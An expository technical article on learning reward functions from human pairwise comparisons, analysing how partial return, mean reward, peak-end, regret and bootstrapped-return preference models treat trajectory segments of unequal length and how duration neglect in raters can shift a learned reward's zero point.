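# Duration Neglect and Human Comparisons of Trajectory Segments of Unequal Length

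## How rewards are learned from comparisons, and where length enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what the system should do. People see pairs of examples of the system's behaviour and choose the one they prefer from each pair. A learning program uses many of these choices to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each moment of behaviour. Further training then makes the system more likely to behave in ways that earn high numbers.

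Suppose the two examples are video clips of a simulated robot walking. The robot walks equally well throughout both, but one clip lasts twice as long as the other. A person who adds up the good moments finds twice as much good in the longer clip and strongly prefers it. A person who considers only how well the robot walks has no preference. Most methods for learning rewards assume that people add up the moments, but psychologists have often found that people ignore duration, at least when they look back on an experience and judge it as a whole.

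### Steps, rewards and segments

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a series of steps. At each step the agent (the program that acts) is in some situation, called its state, and picks an action. The action leads to a new state and earns a number, called the reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the two actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "heater on below 70°F". Training searches for the policy that collects the most total reward.

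A thermostat can run indefinitely, but many tasks end. In CartPole, a standard exercise that Lambert also describes, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, and the run ends when the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. A run from start to finish is called an episode. The total reward of a CartPole episode is therefore the number of steps it lasted, so a longer episode is a better one. Reinforcement learning normally scores behaviour by adding up rewards, which is sensible in a task like this.

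The record of an episode, state by state and action by action, is a trajectory. A trajectory segment is a continuous stretch of a trajectory, and its length is the number of steps in it. Write $\sigma$ for a segment, $|\sigma|$ for its length, and $r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The partial return of the segment is the sum of the rewards of all its steps:

$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{|\sigma|-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

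### From choices to a reward function

In the thermostat example a designer wrote the reward. In learning from comparisons nobody does, and the only evidence about it is a list of choices: this segment over that one. To get from choices to rewards, a researcher needs a preference model, a formula for the probability that a person prefers one segment to another if the reward function is such and such. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo system for rating chess players. Each item has a score, and the gap between two scores fixes how often one item beats the other. With partial returns as the scores, the model reads:

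$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)} + e^{R(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2))}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap widens.

If each step of good walking by the robot earns a reward of 0.1, clips of 25 and 50 steps have partial returns of 2.5 and 5. Given this difference of 2.5, the model predicts that a person will choose the longer clip about 92% of the time. An averaging model, which scores a segment by its mean reward per step, gives both clips 0.1 and predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either.

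Fitting runs the formula backwards. The reward function is typically a neural network, which starts out with more or less arbitrary numbers. For every recorded choice, the learning program computes the probability that the current rewards give to the choice the person actually made, and it adjusts the network so that the product of all these probabilities becomes as large as possible. This is the principle of maximum likelihood. In practice programs minimise the equivalent quantity

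$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \log \hat P(\text{chosen segment} \succ \text{rejected segment})$$

where the hats mark estimates and the sum runs over all the comparisons. A choice to which the model gave 92% adds only 0.08 to the loss. Had the person chosen the other clip, the same prediction would have added 2.6. Confident mistakes cost a great deal, so the fit works hardest to remove them.

The person never says which step made the difference. But because the score is a sum over steps, fitting it to the comparisons can still assign credit to individual steps, giving higher rewards to the kinds that recur in preferred segments. This is much of the appeal of partial return, and *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a different preference model, acknowledges that the sum is useful for this reason. Partial return is also by far the most common choice. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in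 *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, observed that nearly all recent work assumed that people's preferences depend only on partial return.

### The 2017 experiments

The version of the method that later work copied comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which agents learned to play Atari video games and control simulated robots. While the agent acted and learned from the current reward estimate, people compared clips of its behavior and the program refitted the estimate to their answers. Most raters were contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They could pick a clip, declare a tie, or say that they could not tell, in which case the comparison was discarded. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. Each robot task used about 700 human answers, and each Atari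 game used 5,500.

The preference model was the formula above, with the estimated reward summed over the clip. Christiano and colleagues added one assumption, that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. They also noted that a plain sum implies the rater is indifferent to when things happen within a clip, so a stumble at the start counts against it as much as one at the end.

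Christiano and colleagues used clips of 1.5 seconds for the robots (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 1.7 seconds for Atari (25 steps). They kept the clips short to get more comparisons from the same human effort. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories; with short clips, the team gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the effort. Longer clips gave the program more information per clip but less per frame. Below a certain length, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening, and above it, their time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The team therefore aimed for the shortest clip in the range where rating time was proportional to length.

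Within a task, the two clips in a pair always had the same number of steps. The paper defines a segment as a sequence of $k$ observations and actions, and $k is the same for both clips, so the instructions to raters contain nothing about length. Raters were to "select the one in which better things happen", going only by what they saw. Some guidance did concern time within a clip. For a robot arm reaching for a target, raters were to judge being near for a while and then far for a while as worse than staying at a medium distance throughout. If the agent in a game had died before the clip began, raters were to treat what followed as average play.

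Christiano and colleagues also removed every episode of variable length from the training environments. They did this because of the agent, not the raters, since the way an episode ends can reveal the task. In CartPole, an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step, whatever it does, will learn to keep the pole up, because a fall ends the episode and the rewards. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and the episode ends at the top. An agent that receives a reward of −1 for every step will learn to get there quickly, because arriving stops the penalties. According to the documentation of imitation, a code library for reward learning, a program can therefore solve either task by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. An experimenter might then credit human feedback with a success that was due to how the episode ended. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues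 let the robots carry on after a fall and replaced the ending with a penalty. In the Atari games, they hid the signals that a life or an episode was over, so that the agent experienced each game as one continuous episode.

### What equal lengths conceal

When both segments have $k$ steps, each partial return is $k$ times the segment's mean reward. Write $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the two means:

$$R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2) = k\,(m_1 - m_2)$$

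A person who averages therefore makes the same choices, with the same probabilities, as a person who adds up rewards that are all $k$ times smaller, so no number of comparisons can tell them apart. The factor $k$ doesn't matter for training either, because it changes the size of the rewards but not their order, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the fitted rewards to a standard spread anyway. Adding a constant to every step's reward also makes no difference, because it adds the same amount to both sums. So the success of the 2017 method is not evidence that people add up rewards. It would have worked about as well with raters who ignored duration, because a pair like the two walking clips could never come up.

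The convention of using segments of equal length has lasted. Knox and colleagues assume equal lengths in their definition of a preference dataset. *UBP2* (2026) uses the summed formula with both segments of length $L$. *PAWS* (2026) keeps to short segments of a fixed length on the grounds that people's preferences over long trajectories are hard to elicit reliably. This is a sound practical reason, but fixing the length prevents the study of how people respond to differences in length. The convention is also built into software. By default, the program documented on imitation's *Preference Comparisons* page cuts trajectories into fragments of 100 steps, and it stops with an error if the trajectories differ in length, unless the user overrides the check.

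### Duration neglect and the peak-end rule

Psychologists use "episode" more loosely, for any experience with a beginning and an end. Duration neglect is the finding that people's overall judgment of an episode depends little or not at all on how long it lasted. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, describe people as judging as if they averaged over the parts of an experience instead of summing them. The peak-end rule is the related finding that the most intense moment and the last moment together predict these judgments well. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, found both patterns but did not think people always neglect duration. They attributed the neglect to attention, because most of their subjects knew which episode had been longer but did not use that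 fact.

Partial return conflicts with both findings because it counts length in full and gives the last moment no more weight than any other. But researchers have largely not tested whether people judge clips of an agent the way they judge their own pains and pleasures. No known study has held the quality of an agent's behaviour constant, varied the length of the clip and asked people to choose.

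### Where lengths differ in practice

Segments of unequal length are common outside experiments that fix the length. The most obvious source is episodes that end in success or failure. When raters compare complete episodes, the lengths differ, and how length relates to quality depends on the task, since good runs are long in CartPole but short in MountainCar.

Recordings of whole tasks can also differ in length. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had evaluators at seven universities make 612 pairwise comparisons of general-purpose robot policies. For each comparison, the evaluator set up a scene, chose a task, and ran two policies one after the other, each until it finished the task or reached a fixed time limit. The evaluator then chose the better policy by whatever criteria seemed right. A robot that finishes promptly leaves a shorter recording than one that fumbles until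 the time limit. This difference in length did not harm the ranking, because Atreya and colleagues fitted scores to whole policies, not single steps. Anyone fitting a per-step reward to the same recordings would have to decide how length should count.

Software agents' runs also vary in length. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on the WebArena benchmark, and changing how the smaller of two agents picked its actions reduced its average from 15.7 to 14.0 steps per task. That difference between averages is modest, but single runs can differ much more. In the user study of *Atlas* (2026), an interface for reviewing the work of research agents, the agents ran for 83.9 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 23.7. A run one standard deviation above that average takes about 1.8 times as long as a run one below it, which is nearly the ratio of the two walking clips.

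The most common case is text, since people who compare two answers from a language model are nearly always comparing answers of different lengths. Lambert explains that the standard reward model for text takes the question and the complete answer and returns a single score, so the Bradley-Terry model compares two scores without summing over words. A longer answer therefore has no automatic advantage or disadvantage. But the score can still depend on length, and if raters lean towards longer answers, the reward model can learn to do the same. Lambert lists this fault, called length bias, among the method's known difficulties.

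## What the main preference models predict when segments differ in length

The prediction that a person will choose the longer walking clip 92% of the time depends on each step being worth 0.1. Comparisons of equal-length clips can't establish that number. They can show how much better one kind of step is than another, but they can't identify the reward offset, a constant added to the reward of every step. The offset determines which steps count as gains and which as losses.

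### The algebra of the offset

Add $c$ to the reward of every step. The partial return of a segment with $n$ steps then rises by $cn$. For two segments with $n_1$ and $n_2$ steps, the difference between the new partial returns is

$$R_c(\sigma_1) - R_c(\sigma_2) = R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2) + c\,(n_1 - n_2)$$

The last term is zero when the lengths are equal, so only comparisons of unequal length can show which value of $c$ is right.

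For the walking clips of 25 and 50 steps, however, lowering every reward in the task by 0.1 makes a step of good walking worth nothing, so the prediction falls from 92% to 50%. Lowering every reward by 0.2 makes each step worth −0.1, and the prediction falls to 8%. One pair of unequal length is therefore enough to distinguish the three reward functions, even though they make identical predictions for every pair of equal length.

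A learning program could therefore estimate the offset from people's choices. If people chose the longer clip 92% of the time, the gap in partial return would have to be 2.5, which 25 extra steps worth 0.1 each would produce. This works only if people sometimes choose the shorter clip, because someone who adds up rewards and always chooses the longer one reveals only that a step is worth more than zero. The estimate also assumes that people add up rewards, and the program would compute an offset even if they didn't.

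### Why the offset matters

If every trajectory in a task has the same length, the offset is harmless because it raises all the totals by the same amount and doesn't change their order. Knox and colleagues use a small grid world to show what happens when lengths differ. The agent earns −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, where the episode ends. From a square five steps away, the direct route earns −5 and a 50-step detour earns −50, so the best policy is to go straight to the goal. Adding 2 to every reward changes these totals to 5 and 50, and an agent that never reaches the goal collects reward forever, so the best policy becomes to avoid the goal.

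Partial return does not show which version is right. Every two-step segment that stops before the end earns −2 in the first version and 2 in the second, whether the agent is moving toward the goal or away from it. A person who only added up rewards would have no preference between any two of these segments.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, give a more general rule for deterministic tasks without discounting. The rule concerns loops, which are segments that begin and end in the same state. If any loop has a positive total reward, the best policy never ends the episode, because the agent can repeat that loop without limit. The best policy does end the episode if every loop has a negative total. An offset of $c$ adds $c$ for each step of a loop, so a large enough offset gives some loop a positive total.

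An offset that is too low causes the opposite problem. In another of the 2022 paper's grid worlds, a delivery van earns 50 for reaching its destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Every other move earns −1. If the destination is 12 moves away and a sheep is 2 moves away, driving to the destination earns 39 in total and hitting the sheep earns −51. The offset adds $12c$ to the first total and $2c$ to the second, so reaching the destination earns $90 + 10c$ more than hitting the sheep. When $c$ is below −9, this difference is negative, and the van earns more by hitting the sheep.

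Imitation learning, where a program learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons, has the same problem. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) names the two effects seen in CartPole and MountainCar: survival bias, where positive rewards prolong the episode, and termination bias, where negative rewards cut it short. Both arise because the programs implicitly give the end of an episode a reward of 0. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that isolates these biases. In both tasks, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state and stop early. Every reward is 1 in the first task and −1 in the second. A program biased toward stopping early will do badly on the first task and well on the second, even if it has learned nothing from the demonstrations.

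### What equal-length comparisons can identify

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if its choices are always enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They assume an unlimited supply of choices that follow the model exactly and cover every pair of segments of some fixed length. They prove that partial return is not identifiable in variable-horizon tasks, which have at least one state from which trajectories of different lengths are possible. As shown above, two reward functions that differ by a constant produce the same choices but can have different optimal policies. The definition covers only pairs of equal length, so the theorem doesn't rule out recovering the constant from unequal pairs.

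Some ambiguities of this kind are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The data are good enough for a purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data serve that purpose equally well. When the purpose is to find an optimal policy, reward functions that differ only by an offset pass this test in a task of fixed length but fail it in the goal-reaching grid.

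### Padding with an absorbing state

Knox and colleagues repair partial return by assuming that when an agent finishes an episode, it enters an absorbing state, where nothing further happens and the reward is 0. They then include segments that finish early, such as a three-step segment with one real step that reaches the goal and two notional steps in the absorbing state. To make such segments, they took a segment that ended at a terminal state, removed its first one or two steps, and added the same number of notional steps at the end. They paired each result with the original.

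Both segments in such a pair nominally have three steps, but the offset applies only to real steps because the absorbing state's reward is fixed. If the segments contain $m_1$ and $m_2$ real steps, the offset adds $c(m_1 - m_2)$ to the difference in partial return. Padding therefore lets a method that requires equal lengths compare segments of unequal length, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that one can view the segments as equal or unequal. In simulations on 100 randomly generated grid worlds, partial return performed worse when they left these segments out, and its performance dropped severely when they did the same with human choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives the identifiability problem as the likely reason that partial return also learned poorly from some later sets of human choices.

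Knox and colleagues call the repair imperfect because it adds knowledge about the task that isn't in the raters' choices and assumes that raters assign zero value to the time after an episode. They doubt that raters always do, since finishing one task may free the agent to start another.

Suppose that a rater values each step of free time at $v$. A segment of $k$ steps, of which $m$ are real, is then worth the rewards of the real steps plus $v(k-m)$. This total equals $vk$ plus the sum of $r - v$ over the real steps. When both segments have $k$ steps, the constant $vk$ cancels, so the program learns $r - v$ for each step instead of $r$. Subtracting $v$ is sensible if the agent will use its free time for something worth $v$ per step. If the agent will sit idle, the learned reward makes it stop too soon.

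*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), an imitation-learning method, learns a reward for the absorbing state instead of fixing the value at 0. It learns this reward from the expert's demonstrations, which contain evidence about whether the expert wanted to reach the end. But an episode may end in success or failure, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* argues that the method cannot handle several kinds of ending.

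### Offsets chosen without comment

A learning program has to use some offset, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to have a mean of zero, noting that the comparisons did not determine the offset. This did no harm because their agents never experienced the end of an episode. In the goal-reaching grid, where every step earns −1, the same shift would make every reward 0 and leave the agent no reason to reach the goal.

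Other researchers pass the network's output through the tanh function, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. This rules out very large offsets but does not select among the rest. A third practice is L2 regularisation, which penalises the squares of the numbers the program learns. If the penalty applies to the rewards themselves, the offset that minimises it gives them a mean of zero, as normalisation does. Knox and colleagues point out that the papers using these methods do not discuss what the methods assume about people's wishes. For example, a mean of zero gives every better-than-average step a positive reward, so an agent that can repeat such a step indefinitely has no reason to finish.

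### Scores that ignore length

The offset is a problem of partial return. Under the averaging model, adding $c$ to every reward raises each segment's mean by exactly $c$, whatever its length:

$$\bar R(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

If people choose by mean reward, adding the same offset to the reward at every step raises both segments' means equally, and the two increases cancel. Even comparisons of unequal length then contain no information about the offset, so a program that needs it must get it from another source.

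Some work that otherwise assumes rewards are summed also uses averages. *SP3O* tested its method against three that compare whole trajectories, using simulated raters for those three. The simulation multiplied the difference in total reward by 10 and divided it by the episode's length, so that a given difference in average reward led to the same choice probability in short and long tasks. Both trajectories in a pair had the same length, so this adjusted how decisive the simulated raters were without making them ignore length within a pair.

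The peak-end rule can also serve as a preference model. In a simple version, the score is the average of two rewards, that of the most intense step and that of the last:

$$\text{PE}(\sigma) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{\text{peak}} + r_{\text{end}})$$

The most intense step is the one whose reward is farthest from zero, in either direction. An offset can therefore change which step is the peak. If the peak stays at the same step, the offset cancels, as it does for the mean.

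Continuing behaviour of the same quality for longer changes neither the mean nor the peak-end score. The two scores differ from each other when the added steps are of a different quality. If five steps that each earn −1 are added to ten steps that each earn −4, the partial return falls from −40 to −45, but the mean rises from −4 to −3 and the peak-end score rises from −4 to −2.5. With only one added step, the mean would rise to about −3.7, while the peak-end score would still rise to −2.5. A person who judges by either score will prefer the longer segment, even though it contains more bad steps.

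### Regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far an agent's decisions fall short of the best ones available. Write $V^*(s)$ for the total reward that an optimal policy would earn on average from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the total if the agent first takes action $a$ and behaves optimally afterwards. The difference between them is what the action costs. The regret of a segment is the sum of these costs:

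$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

The person is more likely to choose the segment with less regret, and the probability is the logistic function of the difference in regret. $Q^*$ averages over what might happen next, so an agent gets no credit for a foolish gamble that pays off.

If the task involves no chance, the cost of a step is $V^*(s_t) - [r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})]$. When we add up these costs, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving

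$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left[ R(\sigma) + V^*(s_n) \right]$$

In the goal-reaching grid, $V^*$ of a square is the negative of its distance from the goal. Regret is then the number of steps taken minus the number of squares of progress towards the goal. Two steps towards the goal have a regret of $2 - 2 = 0$, and two steps away from it have a regret of $2 + 2 = 4$. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so a person who adds up rewards is indifferent between them. A person who judges by regret chooses the segment that moves towards the goal about 98% of the time.

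Segment length affects regret differently from how it affects partial return. An optimal step adds no regret, so two steps towards the goal and twenty steps towards it both have a regret of zero. Each step away from the goal adds 2, so twenty such steps have ten times the regret of two. Adding steps to a segment can increase its regret or leave it unchanged, but can't reduce it.

If people had no preference between the 25-step and 50-step walking clips, this could reflect either duration neglect or judgment by regret. When the robot walks optimally, both clips have zero regret, so a person who notices every step and judges every decision would also have no preference. Lengthening a bad stretch of behaviour is more informative, because a person who averages will still be indifferent, while a person who judges by regret will object more to the longer clip.

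When behaviour is good but not perfect, the regret model can predict the opposite preference from partial return. If the robot earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 0.12, and this shortfall has no later effects, the regret is 0.5 for the shorter clip and 1 for the longer one. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the longer clip only 38% of the time, while partial return still predicts 92%.

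Regret can still favor the longer segment. If two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, then $V^*(s_0)$ is the same for both and $V^*(s_n)$ is zero, so regret and partial return give the same predictions. For example, if a CartPole run can last at most 500 steps, a run that ends after 100 has a regret of 400, and a person who judges by regret prefers longer runs as strongly as one who adds up rewards.

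Knox and colleagues prove that regret, unlike partial return, is identifiable, even from segments of equal length. If an offset changes which actions are best, it also changes which segments have less regret, so people's choices would show it. The regret model relies on the strong assumption that the rater can recognise optimal behaviour. *SP3O* objects that people may not know the optimal policy, in which case they have nothing to measure regret against.

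### Bootstrapped return

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, make a different objection. If a rater has false beliefs about how a task works, a model based on regret can misrepresent those beliefs as goals. In their example, a robot is looking for treasure. One segment takes it one step to the left and the other takes it two steps towards the treasure. If each step has a reward of −1, the partial returns are −1 and −2, so a person who adds up rewards favours the shorter segment, though most people would probably favour the longer one. But someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may reasonably prefer the step to the left. A designer who uses the regret model and assumes the rater knows that the grid doesn't wrap around will conclude that the rater wants the robot to go left.

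Their alternative is the bootstrapped return, which adds the rater's estimate of the reward still to come:

$$B(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_n)$$

Here $V$ has no star because it represents what the rater expects, which may be wrong. The program learns $r$ and $V$ together, so it can attribute the appeal of the left edge to $V$ without treating the edge as a goal. Marklund and Van Roy define the score explicitly for two segments of different lengths. If the rater expects optimal behaviour in a deterministic task, the bootstrapped return equals $V^*(s_0)$ minus the regret, so the two models make the same predictions for segments that start in the same state.

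For a task that goes on indefinitely, the estimate of future reward could be infinite. Marklund and Van Roy deal with this by measuring every reward relative to $\bar r$, the long-run average that the rater expects. To see what this does to length, imagine that the rater considers a very long period of $N$ steps, of which the clip shows only the beginning. Let each visible step earn $r$ and each later step earn $\bar r$. The totals for the walking clips are

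$$25r + (N-25)\,\bar r \qquad\text{and}\qquad 50r + (N-50)\,\bar r$$

The longer clip is ahead by $25(r - \bar r)$. Its 25 extra steps of visible walking replace 25 steps that the rater would otherwise have imagined, so each adds only the difference between its reward and the average. If the robot walks exactly as well as the rater expects it to walk later, the extra steps add nothing. With $r = 0.1$ and $\bar r = 0.08$, the model predicts people will choose the longer clip 62% of the time. With $\bar r = 0.12$, it predicts 38%, the same as the regret model.

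One of Marklund and Van Roy's simulations shows the same effect in a task with a goal. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the goal corner and 0 elsewhere. The rater expects it to reach the corner and stay, so the expected long-run average is 1 per step. Relative to that average, a step in the corner is worth 0 and a step anywhere else is worth −1. Extra steps in the corner therefore add nothing to a segment's total, even though the rater wants the robot to be there.

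Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms about how people's preferences relate to one another, any reward function that explains the comparisons in this way also ranks the agent's possible futures correctly. The constant $\bar r$ depends on what the rater imagines, but it does not affect this ranking because all the futures are infinitely long. Their experiments used only simulated raters who followed the model exactly, and every segment had three steps, so they did not test how the model treats unequal lengths.

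### Five predictions compared

In the table below, a good stretch is a segment in which every step earns $g$, and a bad stretch is one in which every step earns $-b$, where $g$ and $b$ are positive. Each stretch is extended by $m$ more steps of the same kind. Regret is negated so that a higher score is always better. The row for bootstrapped return assumes that the task never ends, that rewards are measured relative to the expected average, and that the extra steps do not alter the agent's later prospects.

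| Score | Formula | Longer good stretch | Longer bad stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_t r_t$ | Rises by $mg$ | Falls by $mb$ |
| Mean reward | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t r_t$ | No change | No change |
| Peak-end | $\frac{1}{2}(r_{\text{peak}} + r_{\text{end}})$ | No change | No change |
| Regret, with a minus sign | $-\sum_t [V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)]$ | No change if every step is optimal; otherwise falls | Falls with every suboptimal step |
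| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_t r_t + V(s_n)$ | Changes by $m(g - \bar r)$ | Changes by $-m(b + \bar r)$ |

If raters are indifferent to the length of a good stretch, only the first row is ruled out. If they are indifferent to the length of a bad stretch, regret is also ruled out, but this doesn't prove that they neglect duration. A rater who expects the agent to carry on just as badly has $\bar r = -b$, which makes the change in the last row zero. Raters may well expect this after watching a robot stumble for two seconds, and *SP3O*, which uses a discounted form of the bootstrapped return, assumes that they can extrapolate from the behaviour they see.

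An experimenter could test for this by controlling what raters believe will happen after each clip. If they know that the robot shuts off as soon as the clip ends, there is no future reward to estimate, so the bootstrapped return equals the partial return. A rater who had been extrapolating should then prefer the shorter of two bad clips, while a rater who averages should remain indifferent.

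## What goes wrong when raters ignore length and the learner adds up rewards

If raters ignore length and a program fits partial return to their choices anyway, the resulting reward function can have its zero in the wrong place, even if it predicts the choices quite well. Some worthwhile steps then count as losses, or some steps not worth taking count as gains. The derivation of this bias and the worked examples below are original to this text. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) is the closest published analysis. It covers "annotator misspecification", where the learning program assumes one formula for people's choices and people follow another.

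### Why no reward function fits

Take two stretches of behaviour of the same quality, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ steps, and let $r$ be the reward that the program assigns to each step. A program that adds up rewards predicts that a person will choose the first stretch with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-r(n_1 - n_2)}}$$

A rater who ignores length chooses each stretch half the time. If the lengths differ, the formula gives a probability of one half only when $r = 0$.

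The same argument requires a reward of 0 for behaviour of every quality, including excellent walking, mediocre walking and crawling. But the program would then predict that people have no preference between excellent walking and crawling, and they clearly do. No set of per-step rewards can match all the choices, so the program learns the values that fit them with the smallest error.

Collecting more choices doesn't help. Dumoulin and colleagues show that fitting by maximum likelihood amounts to minimising the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the program's predicted probabilities are from the rater's. If the program and the rater use the same formula, the divergence can reach zero and the program recovers the rater's preferences. Otherwise some divergence usually remains even with unlimited data, and the best fit depends on which pairs the experimenter chose to show.

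In one experiment, they trained a language model on choices from two simulated raters, one favouring short sentences and the other long ones, using a fitting formula that assumed a single rater. The model wrote many medium-length sentences, a compromise that neither rater favoured.

### A worked example

Suppose each segment lasts 2 or 4 steps, and its steps all have the same true reward, either 1 or 2. This gives four segments and six possible pairs, and the rater compares each pair equally often. The probability that the rater prefers one segment to another is the logistic function of the difference in their mean rewards. Whatever the segments' lengths, the rater therefore picks each one half the time if their mean rewards are equal, and picks the one with the higher mean 73% of the time if they differ.

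The program has to find two numbers, the reward $a$ for a step of quality 1 and the reward $b$ for a step of quality 2. The example is symmetric: swapping the two qualities and reversing the signs of the rewards leaves the fit unchanged. Since there is only one best fit, it must have $a = -b$. Write $\Lambda$ for the logistic function. The likelihood is highest when

$$2\Lambda(2b) + 2\Lambda(4b) + 6\Lambda(6b) + 4\Lambda(8b) = 12\Lambda(1) + 1$$

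The right-hand side is 9.77, and the left-hand side is 9.78 at $b = 0.15$, so the program gives a reward of about −0.15 to a step of quality 1 and +0.15 to a step of quality 2. The table compares the choices these rewards predict with the rater's actual choices.

| Choice | Rater | Summing program |
|---|---|---|
| Long over short, both quality 1 | 50% | 43% |
| Long over short, both quality 2 | 50% | 57% |
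| Short quality 2 over short quality 1 | 73% | 65% |
| Short quality 2 over long quality 1 | 73% | 71% |
| Long quality 2 over short quality 1 | 73% | 71% |
| Long quality 2 over long quality 1 | 73% | 77% |

No prediction is off by more than about 8 percentage points. Whenever the rater prefers one segment, the program correctly predicts which one, so counting only correct favourites would not reveal these errors.

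The two learned rewards differ by 0.3 instead of 1, which is a harmless change of scale. The harm comes from the zero point, which now lies halfway between the two qualities, so a step of quality 1 has a learned reward of −0.15 and a step of quality 2 has 0.15. An agent that can end the episode and collect nothing further will do so rather than take a step of quality 1, although that step is worth taking. It will also pass up good steps when too many mediocre ones come first. Four steps of quality 1 followed by three of quality 2 are truly worth 10, but their learned total is −0.15, so the agent ends the episode immediately.

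The sign of a learned reward also depends on the other steps in the data. This rater responds only to differences in mean reward, so they would make the same choices if the two qualities were worth 2 and 3. A step worth 2 would then get −0.15 instead of the +0.15 it got in the original example. If the qualities were worth −2 and −1, the step worth −1 would get +0.15, and an agent able to repeat it would do so for as long as possible.

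Suppose the rater's score is a weighted average of the segment's mean and its total. In the original example, the learned reward for quality 1 is then negative only if the total has a weight below about 13%. Even a modest weight on length therefore keeps the sign right in this example, though the learned reward is still too low relative to that for quality 2.

Results are mixed on how much a mistaken model of people harms reward learning. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model can cause a large error in the learned reward. It also gives conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error, and in its experiments more accurate models consistently gave more accurate rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes related proofs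 by Skalse and Abate that the Boltzmann model of noisy choice tolerates a fairly wide range of specific errors. Both sets of results concern learning from demonstrations.

### When every step costs the same

Time often matters because each step uses fuel or keeps someone waiting. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every step and raters judge segments by mean reward. Every segment then has a mean of −1, so raters have no preference among them and the program estimates a reward of 0 per step.

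In the goal-reaching grid, the direct route of 5 steps and the detour of 50 now have the same total reward. If the program has also learned a bonus for reaching the goal, both routes earn only that bonus, so the agent has no incentive to take the shorter one.

Discounting can hide this fault. Many training programs multiply rewards by a factor such as 0.99 for every step of delay. The bonus is then worth 95% of its full value after 5 steps and 61% after 50, so the agent takes the direct route. But it does so because of a factor the designer chose, and the raters' choices don't determine whether that factor is too high or too low.

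A learned reward of 0 is less worrying if raters judge by regret. A summing program then gives each optimal step 0 and each step away from the goal −2. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues prove that such rewards preserve the optimal policies, provided the program learns them exactly. The best action in every state earns 0 and everything else earns less, so wandering lowers the agent's total. Errors in the estimates can still do harm, particularly if they give some loop a positive total. Knox and colleagues offer their result as a reason that adding up rewards works well in practice even though people don't seem to judge that way. This explanation does not extend to raters who judge by mean reward, because their judgments don't lead the program to favour steps towards the goal.

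### When the ending dominates

Raters who follow the peak-end rule cause a different distortion. In an experiment described in the next section, people judged a series of discomfort ratings of 2-5-8-4 to be less bad than 2-5-8, where higher numbers are worse, even though the longer series is the shorter one plus another unpleasant moment.

Let $r_4$ be the learned reward for a moment at level 4. When a program adds up the rewards in each series, the first three terms are the same, so the totals differ by $r_4$. To predict a preference for the longer series, $r_4$ must be positive. A logistic rater with peak-end scores of 8 and 6 chooses the longer series 88% of the time, and fitting that pair alone gives $r_4 = 2$. An agent trained on this reward would stay at level 4 rather than end the episode, because every moment of mild discomfort adds 2 to its total.

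A rater who averages discomfort also favors the longer series, but more weakly. The mean falls only from 5 to 4.75, which gives a 56% preference for the longer series and a reward of 0.25.

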